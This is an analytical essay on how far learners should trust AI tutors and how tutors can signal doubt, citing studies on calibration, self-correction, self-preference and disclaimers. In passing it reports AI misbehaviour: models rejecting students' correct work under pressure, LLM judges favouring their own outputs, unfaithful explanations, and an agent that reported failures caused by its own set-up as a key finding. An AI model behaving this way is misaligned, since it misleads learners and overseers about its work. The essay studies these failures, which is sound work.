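If the tutor knows much more than the learner, perhaps she should simply believe it. Hardwig (1985) makes the best-known case for such deference in *Epistemic Dependence*. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer, although he has never examined the evidence, because he has good reason to think that other people have. Experts rely on one another in the same way. He describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because someone who insisted on always doing so would hold cruder and less reliable beliefs. In his view, a layman may raise objections but has to let the expert judge them, unless the layman has grounds to suspect bias or bad faith.

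Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) goes further with its "preemption" condition, quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book. Under this condition, an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons on the matter and is not just added to them. Zagzebski sees no conflict with autonomy, because people defer on the basis of their own conscientious judgement that they will do better by believing the authority.

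*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that replacing all of one's reasons in this way causes problems. In education, a student's own reasons may be poor, but the course exists to improve them. If she sets them aside, she has nothing to check a false claim against.

Philosophers disagree about how to apply these ideas to AI. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems are reliable enough to count as epistemic authorities, but that users should add their outputs to other evidence instead of replacing it. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend comparing AI to human experts against a recent criticism. They say the comparison is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority, not that it is an expert. They add that AI is a new kind of case, in which being a scientific instrument does not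 necessarily rule out being an expert.

Hardwig's account is less favourable to AI tutors than it first appears. He thinks that experts earn deference by carrying out an inquiry, and that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. A tutor that explains the causes of a war has not worked in the archives, so Hardwig would have no reason to object when a student asks which historian a claim comes from. The student is tracing the claim to someone who has the evidence.

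Hardwig also wrote about people who want only a true belief. A patient wants the right diagnosis, while a medical student wants to learn how to make one, which she will not do by deferring on every case. Deference seems right for facts a learner needs in passing. In the subject she is studying, it can only be a starting point, because other people will one day rely on her to have the evidence.

### A tutor that is right 99.9% of the time

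Suppose a tutor makes 10,000 claims to a student in a year and gets ten wrong. If the student judges every claim for herself, she might catch six of the ten errors. But if she also rejects 5% of the correct claims, she loses about 500 true beliefs to avoid six false ones. As far as true beliefs go, Hardwig is right, and she should defer to the tutor.

However, she has to know that the tutor is this good. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in a thousand, she would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen claims without finding a mistake. No student will do that, so she has to rely on other people's tests. The errors may also be concentrated in one topic. If all ten fall among 200 claims about probability, the tutor is wrong 5% of the time on that topic, despite its low average error rate.

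A tutor that gets 99.9% of its claims right can still truthfully tell learners that some of what it says is probably wrong, since the chance of at least one error in 1,000 independent claims is about 63%. It should ask them to accept its claims by default and to check one when they have a particular reason, such as a warning, a contradiction or a decision with serious consequences.

### A learner who doubts only what the tutor tells her to doubt

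A student might check every claim that carries a warning and believe everything else. If the warnings are accurate, she will accept right answers, reject wrong ones and score very well on any measure of discernment. She may still have no judgement of her own. If the tutor moved its warning from a false sentence to a true one, she would doubt the true sentence and believe the false one.

A student who questions only what her tutor flags is like the followers in Goldman's guru example, who believe whatever the guru believes, because she still defers to the tutor about what to question. She doubts a flagged claim just as readily when it is true as when it is false, so her doubt adds no evidence against the claim beyond the tutor's warning. She also accepts any mistake the tutor fails to flag.

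The learner is more independent when she checks a flagged claim than when she follows the tutor's warning about where to look. The tutor does not control what she finds in the textbook, and she may discover that the claim was right. Following the warnings could also become reasonable deference of the kind Zagzebski defends, if she had her own grounds for trusting them. To get those grounds, she would sometimes have to check claims that carry no warning, because checking only the flagged ones can never reveal what the tutor missed.

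The reason a tutor gives for a warning matters more for a learner's independence than the warning itself. The tutor told the statistics student that p assumes the null hypothesis is true, so it may not be the chance that the hypothesis is true. Suppose a month later she reads, with no warning attached, that a medical test detects 90% of people who have a disease, so anyone who tests positive has a 90% chance of having it. This is the same mistake in a new setting. If she questions the claim, the doubt is her own, even though the tutor taught her the reason for it.

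## Which of its own claims a tutor should question

A tutor with calibrated self-criticism questions its claims in proportion to how likely they are to be wrong. In a single reply, it might give the result of a multiplication without a caveat but tell the student to look up a definition.

Some polite habits can look like self-scrutiny. A tutor that fills every sentence with "perhaps" and "I'd suggest" is giving a blanket disclaimer, which doesn't show learners which claims to doubt. Similarly, if a tutor responds to complaints by apologising for right answers as readily as for wrong ones, its apologies don't help learners tell which answers were wrong. To find out whether a tutor's doubts are informative, a teacher should ignore its tone and compare the share of errors among the claims it questioned with the share among those it didn't. If both shares are 5%, the doubts don't help identify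 errors.

### When a check is worth the learner's time

Even a well-placed doubt takes time to settle. A simple rule weighs that time against what the learner could lose. The tutor should suggest a check when

p × L × d > C

Here p is the chance that the claim is wrong, L is the loss if the learner relies on the claim when it is wrong, d is the chance that the check would catch the error, and C is the effort of checking. L and C have to be in the same unit, and minutes are easiest.

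Suppose a student is about to spend 30 minutes on exercises that depend on a definition. If the definition is wrong, she loses the half hour. Looking it up takes 2 minutes and would reveal a mistake 80% of the time. If the chance of error is 5%, the check saves her 0.05 × 30 × 0.8 = 1.2 minutes on average, which is less than the 2 minutes it takes, so the tutor shouldn't suggest it. If the chance is 20%, the check saves 4.8 minutes and the tutor should suggest it. The break-even chance of error is C / (L × d) = 2 / (30 × 0.8), or about 8%, where C is the time the check takes, L is the time lost if the definition is wrong, and d is the chance that the check reveals the mistake.

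A tutor therefore needs to consider more than its confidence when deciding whether to warn. If five hours of project work depend on a claim that is 99% likely to be right, a two-minute check is worthwhile because it saves an expected 2.4 minutes (0.01 × 300 × 0.8). The tutor needn't flag a shaky remark about when a mathematician was born if nothing depends on the date. The rule also excludes checks that are unlikely to catch errors. Asking the same chatbot "are you sure?" takes seconds, but d may be close to zero.

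A tutor can use this rule without knowing the exact loss. With a 5% chance of error and the same two-minute check, checking is worthwhile whenever the loss exceeds 2 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 50 minutes. The tutor usually doesn't know whether the student has an exam tomorrow or is just curious, but it can ask what the answer is for and then judge whether the loss would be more or less than 50 minutes.

Some losses can't be measured in minutes. A false belief about probability may last for years, and a nursing student's wrong dose may hurt someone. For claims like a drug dose, always suggesting a check seems better than relying on a calculation that includes an invented number.

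The rule also ignores the chance that a novice misreads the textbook and drops a claim that was right. If she does this with 10% of right claims and loses 30 minutes each time, then at a 20% chance of error she loses another 0.8 × 0.1 × 30 = 2.4 minutes per check on average. The benefit falls from 4.8 minutes to 2.4, which barely justifies the check. However, the rule treats checking only as lost time, when it can also be good practice. Frequent warnings may also lose their effect on learners, which experiments would need to test.

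Adding a term to the rule would fix each of these omissions. Estimating p is the serious difficulty, because a tutor that can't tell a 5% risk from a 20% risk can't use the rule.

### Where tutors go wrong

An average error rate is a poor basis for deciding which claims to question. Herklotz and colleagues found an error rate of 6.99% in GPT-4's feedback on the mock exam in Munich. With the same half hour at stake, the same two-minute check would save an expected 1.7 minutes, so a tutor that applied this average to every piece of feedback would never warn anyone. But the error rate was about 11% for feedback on wrong answers and 2.6% for feedback on right answers. Checking would save an expected 2.7 minutes for the first and 0.6 for the second, so a tutor using these rates would warn students only about its feedback on wrong answers.

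The errors were even more concentrated by question. GPT-4 made no errors on 13 of the 38 questions. On a question about quartiles, it used figures from an earlier table in 34 pieces of feedback, almost half of those it wrote for that question. On another, it treated a yes-or-no variable (whether a household had children) as the number of children, and did so 30 times. These two mistakes account for 64 of the 167 faulty pieces of feedback. In 14 more, GPT-4 showed students one formula for the chi-squared statistic but explained the steps of another.

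Most of these mistakes came from GPT-4 losing track of which table, variable coding or method the exercise was using, rather than from gaps in its knowledge of statistics. A tutor should therefore doubt its answers more when an exercise has several parts that revise one another, even if the topic is elementary.

Tutors also make mistakes when they judge a learner's reasoning. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, a 2026 benchmark, tested seven tutoring agents on propositional logic, using 10,836 pairs of student solutions and agent feedback. The agents were almost always right about the best possible steps, but they too often accepted wrong solutions and rejected valid ones that were longer or clumsier than necessary. Changing how much context the agents had about the solution did not remove the problem. The paper interprets this as a limit of the models' architecture, though seven agents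 with similar training could share these errors for other reasons.

Older models had a cruder version of this fault. *TutorGym* (2025) tested four models from 2024 on marking individual steps in tutoring software, and none did better than chance at recognising incorrect steps. On one set of mathematics tutors, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised 81% of the correct steps and 25% of the incorrect ones. A model that marked nearly every step correct would get similar scores.

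Current models are far better at finding plain mistakes. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 200 engineering problems about the forces in trusses, the triangulated frames that hold up bridges and roofs. When a student's solution contained a planted error and the student asked whether it was correct, the models identified the faulty step in 90.4% to 100% of cases. These figures are an upper bound on real performance because the solutions were neatly typeset, each contained a single error, and the error was nearly always in the first or second step.

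The models differed much more on correct solutions. In this test, the student insisted that her solution was wrong, said that her professor and the answer key had a different result, and asked where the mistake was.

| Model | Solved the problem itself | Confirmed the student's correct work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
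| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

Some of these rejections come from models that could not solve the problem. But even on problems that a model had solved, Apostolakis and colleagues found that it rejected the student's correct solution in 1.6% to 50% of cases, depending on the model. They did not run the test with a neutral question, so although sycophancy is the natural explanation, some models may just tend to find fault. An answer key that disagreed with the student's solution would also be evidence of a mistake, though a model that can work out the forces itself has better evidence.

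It seems fair to infer from these results that a tutor should doubt its verdicts on a learner's work at least as much as its other statements of fact. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would look like an excellent tutor to anyone who tested only its answers. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), a benchmark for school mathematics tutoring, classes a misjudged answer as a factual error, along with wrong calculations and flawed definitions. A verdict can also fail in more ways, because the tutor has to both know what is right and read the student's work correctly. If it does each of these 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it does both only about 90% of the time.

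A tutor should question its verdicts on unusual methods, on work it has just called wrong, and on work where it changed its mind under pressure. It can confirm a textbook solution without hedging.

### How a model can find its doubtful claims

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, as a percentage. These figures are calibrated if, for example, claims rated 80% likely to be right are right 80% of the time. The decision rule requires calibrated figures, but they must also be lower for wrong claims than for right ones. A tutor that attached "93% sure" to all 2,389 pieces of feedback in Munich would have been almost perfectly calibrated, because 93% of them were free of errors, but it would not have helped students decide what to check. Training can improve the figures models give by default.

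A second method ignores what the model says about itself and looks at whether it repeats itself. A developer has the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and compares the answers. If they conflict, at least some are wrong. Two answers can differ in wording and agree in substance, so the comparison has to be between meanings. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) sort the answers into groups with the same meaning and calculate the "semantic entropy":

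H = −Σ qₖ log₂ qₖ

where qₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten answers all mean the same, H is 0. If nine agree and one differs, it is about 0.47, and an even split between two meanings gives 1. A tutor could save its warnings for claims with high entropy.

This would probably have caught the mistake about the quartiles. GPT-4 used the wrong table for about half of the students, which suggests that it wavered between the two. If a model picks the wrong table half of the time at random, the chance that five attempts all use the same table is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. (The students' answers differed, so the wavering may not have been random.)

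Checking whether a model's sampled answers agree does not catch errors that the model makes every time. A model that has learned the popular misreading of p-values may give it in ten answers out of ten, with an entropy of 0. Low entropy shows only that an answer is stable, and common misconceptions are very stable. The method is therefore weakest for the errors that students are also most likely to have heard elsewhere. It also takes several times as much computation, so a developer might reserve it for important claims.

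External checks avoid this problem because they don't rely on the model's opinion. A tutor can run the code it recommends, do arithmetic with a calculator or find the passage in the course textbook. In *LeanTutor* (2026), a language model talks to the mathematics student, while a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, handles the reasoning. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* recommends a similar division of work for logic. Apostolakis and colleagues solved every truss problem by two independent methods and kept only the problems whose answers matched. A truss tutor could do the same before marking a student's work.

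An external check can fail if the model misuses it. In Munich, GPT-4 probably marked 0.3021 euros wrong because the lecturers' solution gave the figure as "30 cents". A theorem prover can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but if the model mistranslated the student's words into symbols, that proof isn't the student's. Theorem provers also can't check claims about subjects like the causes of a war. On such subjects, the best available check is often one the tutor suggests to the learner, such as finding which historian makes the claim.

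### Why rereading its own work is not enough

Early results cast doubt on whether a tutor can correct its own mistakes just by reviewing each reply before sending it. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that models reviewing their own reasoning could make it worse when they had no outside information about whether it was right. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) cites a survey by Kamoi and colleagues that found no consensus that models reliably fix their own mistakes without an outside signal.

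A model might fail to fix a mistake because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message contained it (for example, that 1 + 1 is 3). In the other, the mistake stood in the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model could carry on from there. A model that corrects the user but not itself has the knowledge and fails to apply it. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

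1 − (share of own errors corrected) / (share of the user's errors corrected).

If a model corrects 80% of the mistakes in a user's message and 28% of the same mistakes in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average across 14 openly available models was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, still had a blind spot of 41.4%, and the average was 62.8% on non-arithmetic tasks that involved logic and keeping track of objects.

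Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake shrank the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which seldom show anyone correcting their own mistakes partway through an answer. In several common collections of such examples, the typical text contained no words like "wait" or "hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical text contained between 30 and 170 such words.

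These findings suggest showing a tutor its own explanation as if a student had brought it in. This is easy to do, but the gain is likely to be small. Most of Tsui's figures come from planted mistakes that the models could easily recognise. When the models had really made the mistakes, presenting them as someone else's led to a correction in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. The models may have been unable to recognise the rest, whoever they were attributed to. This lower range matters more for a tutor because its real errors are not planted.

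The 14 models were also not reasoning models, and most leading models now are. Reasoning models see plenty of self-correction in training, so the blind spot is probably smaller today, but it has not disappeared in practice. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models for the research group Epoch AI. It capped their output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. GPT-6 Astra needed to check whether its own set-up had produced the result. Rereading the report for slips would not have helped, because the text followed from the data.

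### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to judge its own output more favourably than equally good output from others. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues reported that models could recognise their own summaries of news articles and favoured them, and that models that were better at recognising their own summaries favoured them more. A tutor with this bias would judge its own explanations too leniently.

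The size of the bias is disputed, because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right to. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) looked only at questions on which a judging model's own answer was worse than a rival's. It measured how often the judge still voted for its own answer, then replaced that answer with an equally bad one from a third model and measured again. If the judge errs only because the question is hard, it should vote for the replacement just as often. Judges mostly did, and errors of this kind accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Correcting for them reduced the rate from 39% to 7% for one version of Llama 3.1, but only from 44% to 23% for a version of Gemma 2.

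In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers that two other models had scored as equally good. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) counts eight of the 20 models in that study as favouring their own answers and nine as favouring other models' answers. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did. It made little difference whether the judges could see who had written the answers.

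A model can favour its own work without recognising it as its own, which may explain that last result. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes a proposal by Wataoka and colleagues that models prefer familiar text, meaning text whose words they would have predicted. A model's own text is familiar to it almost by definition. Favouring text for being familiar would do the same damage in a tutor as favouring text for being its own, and it would also affect how the tutor judged students' work. A clumsy but valid proof is unfamiliar text, which might be why the logic tutors rejected such proofs, although the benchmark did not test this.

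*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* concludes from earlier work that self-preference bias is clearest when models judge the quality of free-form text. Its own tests, in which models revised answers against requirements that a program could check, showed little or none. This suggests that a tutor is more likely to be biased when it compares its explanation of a poem with the student's than when it checks its own sum. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% by having models judge separate qualities one at a time instead of giving an overall verdict.

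Yang and colleagues found that more capable models often had a larger bias toward their own outputs, including several that were good at telling strong answers from weak ones. A strong model's work does not always deserve that preference. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that the group sets for its employees. If a tutor preferred its own version of an essay to a student's better one, the cause could be self-preference or a failure to see why the student's version is better, but the difference would not matter to the student.

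### Reasons that are not the real reasons

When a tutor explains its answer, it generates more text, which may not describe how it reached that answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by inserting mistakes into a model's written reasoning. If the conclusion stayed the same, it had not depended on the altered step. How often this happened varied widely between tasks. Apostolakis and colleagues mention a related failure, in which a model can identify the flaw in an unsolvable mechanics problem and still report the problem as solved. They did not grade the explanations that their 13 models gave to students, and they note that a model can name the right step for the wrong reason.

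A tutor's account of its own uncertainty deserves little trust, so a good warning gives reasons from the subject being taught. If a tutor says "I'm unsure because I saw few examples of this in training," the student can't check the claim, and the tutor may have no way of knowing whether it is true. A better warning would be "I'm unsure because the definition may assume that the null hypothesis is true." That reason may have nothing to do with what happened inside the model, but the student can check the statistics in a textbook.

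### One standard for its own output and another system's

A tutor should examine its own explanation exactly as it would examine one that a student pasted in from another chatbot. A false definition does the same harm whoever wrote it, and the decision rule contains no term for authorship. A student who watches her tutor criticize another chatbot's summary and then accept its own without checking also learns that scrutiny is only for other people's work. Because models tend to overlook errors in their own replies, a tutor has to make a deliberate effort to treat both equally.

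However, a tutor often has better information about its own claims. It can answer the same question five more times, and it can check the session record to see whether it calculated a number or produced it without a calculation. With a paragraph the student pastes in, it has only the text. If the tutor checked its own claim before sending it, the claim is less likely to be wrong, and telling the student to check it again wastes her time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites a study which found that, on tasks with checkable answers, strong judges' preference for their own answers was mostly justified because those answers were right. A tutor that marked itself down to appear fair would also be miscalibrated, and nine of the models that Yang and colleagues tested already tended to mark themselves down.

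Both arguments can be accepted, because a tutor can apply the same rule to every claim without doubting every claim equally. The value of p can differ between claims, but only for reasons that bear on whether the claim is true. A tutor may therefore use a different p because it ran the calculation, but not because it wrote the sentence. If it receives the same paragraph twice, labelled once as its own and once as another chatbot's, with the same tools and record of checks, it should recommend the same check both times.

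## How disclaimers and expressions of uncertainty change learners' behaviour

A tutor that has identified a doubtful claim still has to get the learner to treat it differently from other claims. In the earlier example of the false definition of a p-value, the tutor could print the same disclaimer under every reply, or it could put its doubt into words ("I'm not sure, but I think p is the chance that the null hypothesis is true"). It could also show a number or a colour, such as "55% confident" or an orange highlight, or point the student to a source or a check, such as the definition in her textbook.

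Whichever form the signal takes, it matters whether it varies with the claim.

### Blanket disclaimers

In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) tested a disclaimer on 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were practising systems of linear equations. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave them error-free hints and feedback that the researchers had programmed in advance. Three times during the exercises, some pupils saw a pop-up warning them that Maddox could make mistakes and advising them to think critically about its guidance. The others saw a pop-up that only asked them to read Maddox's messages carefully.

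Pupils who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per problem step, compared with 0.75 for the others (p = 0.02). The two groups did not differ significantly in number of errors or time taken. Class cancellations kept many pupils from taking the post-test, so the study can't show whether the warning affected learning.

It is unclear whether asking for more hints is a good sign. The hints came from Maddox, so pupils who doubted the fox were still relying on it for help. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the pupils wanted to clarify feedback they weren't sure about, or that the warning made them less sure of themselves. They acknowledge that some pupils overuse hints. Hint use varied so much between pupils that a few heavy users could account for much of the gap. Because Maddox was always right, the experiment couldn't show whether the warning helped anyone catch a mistake.

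*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested disclaimers on a GPT-4 tutor with 199 students in a Canadian university's database course. Students worked alone on a hard question that had several correct options, then revised their answers with the tutor's help. The tutor turned out to be mostly unhelpful on this question. For some students, every response from the tutor ended with a reminder to check the reply.

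Revising lowered students' marks by an average of 0.10 out of 1, but their confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. The average drop in marks was 0.05 for students who saw disclaimers and 0.14 for those who didn't.

Bo and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that disclaimers improved students' performance, or their recommendation that designers use them. The difference in performance has a p-value of 0.06, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the benefit runs from about zero to 0.18 marks. Students who saw disclaimers also changed slightly fewer of their choices (1.04 against 1.26), but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

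Even a clearer result would not have shown that learners were better at telling good advice from bad, because the researchers measured scores only on a question where the tutor's advice was mostly bad.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, found no effect of such a warning on whether medical students changed their diagnoses. The 186 students diagnosed three cases and then read advice, presented as ChatGPT's, in favour of a different diagnosis. Some also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

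As Kıyak and colleagues point out, the students took so little of the advice that the warning had hardly anything to reduce. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so a student who changed her mind wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The trial therefore shows that the warning didn't noticeably change how much advice students took, but it doesn't show how the warning affects people who believe wrong answers.

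In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of experiments, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. They describe an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which 400 people solved reasoning and estimation problems with a language model's advice. A constant disclaimer reduced over-reliance in some conditions but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, as would happen if it made people distrust the advice in general.

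A school can also undo a disclaimer by recommending the tutor. Several students on the database course said they would trust the chatbot because their instructor had approved it. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would count against the tutor, not the student. Blanchard and colleagues similarly point out that companies often promote an AI system as reliable while posting a disclaimer under it.

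### Doubt in words

In 2026, Li and colleagues found that learners adopted fewer wrong answers when their chatbot always expressed doubt, but the effects on learning were mixed. They concluded that the expressions of doubt need to be more credible and that learners need support to keep working when they stop using the chatbot. If every answer sounds doubtful, learners have a reason to give up on the chatbot, but they may not turn to another source, such as a textbook.

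The same study tested a chatbot with shorter replies. Learners became better at detecting errors that involved logical fallacies, probably because a bad step is easier to see in a short argument. They did not consult other resources more often, so the shorter replies seem to have helped them read more critically.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested the effect of expressing doubt in only some replies. They asked 404 American adults eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. All participants could search the internet. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. One of these three groups saw no expressions of doubt. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal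 for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The fourth group had no AI.

People who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% of people whose AI never expressed doubt. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect (67.9%) that was not statistically significant. People without the AI search engine, which was wrong half of the time, got 74.2% right, so the hedges at best brought accuracy back to roughly what it would have been without the AI.

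The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The study can therefore show how hedging affects people when it gives no information about accuracy. The table's values for discernment (d′) and response bias (c) are rough because they come from applying the earlier formulas to group averages.

| | First person, no hedge | First person, hedge | Impersonal, no hedge | Impersonal, hedge |
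|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted | 92.2% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 56.4% | 48.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 0.91 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.79 | −0.59 | −1.04 | −0.50 |

Both kinds of hedge made people less ready to accept answers, whether right or wrong, and neither clearly improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′). Random hedges could have improved this ability by prompting people to check answers. People in the first-person group did report searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, but this extra checking did not clearly raise d′.

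The figures also give mild reassurance that learners will not treat every sentence without a warning as guaranteed. People who never saw a hedge accepted 67% of the wrong answers. People in the other two groups accepted 56% and 67% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, so the missing hedge did not make these answers more convincing. But people had no reason to think that the hedges were accurate, and learners who came to rely on a tutor's warnings might be more inclined to trust an answer without one.

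First-person and impersonal hedges did not differ significantly in their effect on accuracy, but people understood them differently. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI had expressed doubt, people who saw impersonal hedges were more likely to say that the question was hard or that the available information conflicted. People who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the AI. This difference matters for teaching because "It's unclear what a p-value means" falsely suggests that statisticians haven't settled the definition, while "I'm not sure what a p-value means" describes only the tutor.

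First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 when it expressed no doubt). That may be a reasonable response to a search engine that is wrong half the time, but learners would lose out if doubt put them off a good tutor. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guidance page for designers, cites this experiment in recommending first-person hedges. It also cautions that measures against over-reliance can backfire, so designers should test them on their own users.

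The exact phrase matters too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers to trivia questions, depending on the words that introduced them. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between similar phrases may be due to chance.

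The large differences are useful to a tutor. If it thinks a claim is 80% likely to be right but says "I'm not sure, maybe it's…", most learners will probably reject the claim when they should provisionally accept it.

### Numbers and colours

Dan (2026), in *Auditing Student-AI Collaboration*, asked graduate computer science students at Georgia Tech how AI systems should deal with inaccurate information, and analysed 53 answers. One student wanted every reply to include a percentage showing the AI's estimate of how factual it was. Many others asked for links to sources. These answers show what students want, but students may ignore a feature they asked for.

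A percentage is more precise than "pretty sure", but Kim and colleagues note that people, including experts, often misunderstand numerical uncertainty. They also cite an experiment by Bansal and others in which people judged the sentiment of texts and answered questions more accurately when they could see the AI's confidence. The evidence for highlighting is weaker. Bo, Wan and Anderson highlighted the words a model was least confident about. Like the disclaimer they tested, this reduced over-reliance in some conditions but did not generally improve appropriate reliance.

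Models have useful information about how confident they are in their answers, but learners usually don't see it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information fails to reach people. They recorded the probability that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o each assigned to its answer being right. Then they showed the models' answers and explanations, but not the probabilities, to 122 people, who estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

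The researchers scored both sets of estimates by how often a right answer received a higher figure than a wrong one, with 0.5 again meaning chance. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations had conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities, and on the multiple-choice questions people mostly erred by believing the answers too much.

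In a second experiment with 179 people, the models explained their answers with high, medium or low confidence, and at different lengths. People trusted an answer more when the explanation sounded more confident. They also trusted it more when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This fits with Li and colleagues' finding about shorter replies. If a tutor expresses doubt about a claim and then defends it at length, the defence may cancel the effect of the warning.

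Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, such as low-confidence wording for an answer to which the model assigned a low probability. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and separated right from wrong answers better than estimates based on the ordinary explanations. This is good evidence that expressions of uncertainty work better when they vary with the claim. It is indirect because nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence, so nobody could learn to rely on the wording.

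Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's estimates but did not make their answers more accurate. People could choose their own answer to each multiple-choice question after seeing the model's, and they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose something else, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. Many learners also lack that knowledge, and an accurate confidence figure will not supply it.

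### Sources and checks

Pointing learners to a source gives them somewhere to find the right answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and others that separated the effects of explanations and sources. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. The reviewers interpret this to mean that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

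However, people often don't open the sources. In the 2024 medical experiment, participants said they had read the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the answers, depending on the group, but clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it. A list of links can therefore reassure people who never read them, even if the chatbot invented the links.

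A tutor can make this less likely by asking for something that the learner can only get from the source. For example, instead of "See chapter 4", which is easy to skip, the tutor can say "Find the definition of a p-value in chapter 4 and tell me what comes after the word 'if'". The learner has to open the book to answer, so her answer shows the tutor whether she did. Asking this way seems likely to work better, but none of these experiments tested it.

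It may also help to tell learners where a tutor tends to go wrong. In an experiment by Cabrera and others, summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, people received descriptions of the kinds of case in which an AI system tended to fail. They became better at detecting its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three tasks. A statistics tutor could similarly tell students that it sometimes takes figures from the wrong table in multi-part exercises. This is less specific than a warning about one claim, but students can use it even when the tutor hasn't noticed its mistake.

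### Why a constant warning may fade

People tend to respond less and less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. This could happen with a disclaimer that appears under every reply for a year, but the experiments with disclaimers were too short to measure it. The pupils in Tokyo practised for two sessions of about 15 minutes, the database students did one assignment and the medical students judged three cases. Bo and colleagues remark that disclaimers may lose their effect over time, but they did not test this.

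Even before its effect fades, a constant warning makes checking inefficient because it doesn't show learners which claims to check. If a tutor makes 1,000 claims and 50 are wrong, a learner who checks claims at random will find, on average, one error in every 20 checks.

Now suppose the tutor instead attaches warnings to 60% of its wrong claims and 5% of its right ones. It will give about 78 warnings, 30 of them about real errors, so a learner who checks the flagged claims will find a mistake nearly two times in five. The other 922 claims contain 20 errors, or about 2%. The advantage shrinks quickly if the tutor flags more of its right claims. At 20%, it gives 220 warnings, and only one in seven is about an error. In the earlier example, a two-minute look at the textbook was worthwhile when the chance of error was above 8%, so even these warnings would justify checking, but the blanket disclaimer,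 at 5%, would not.

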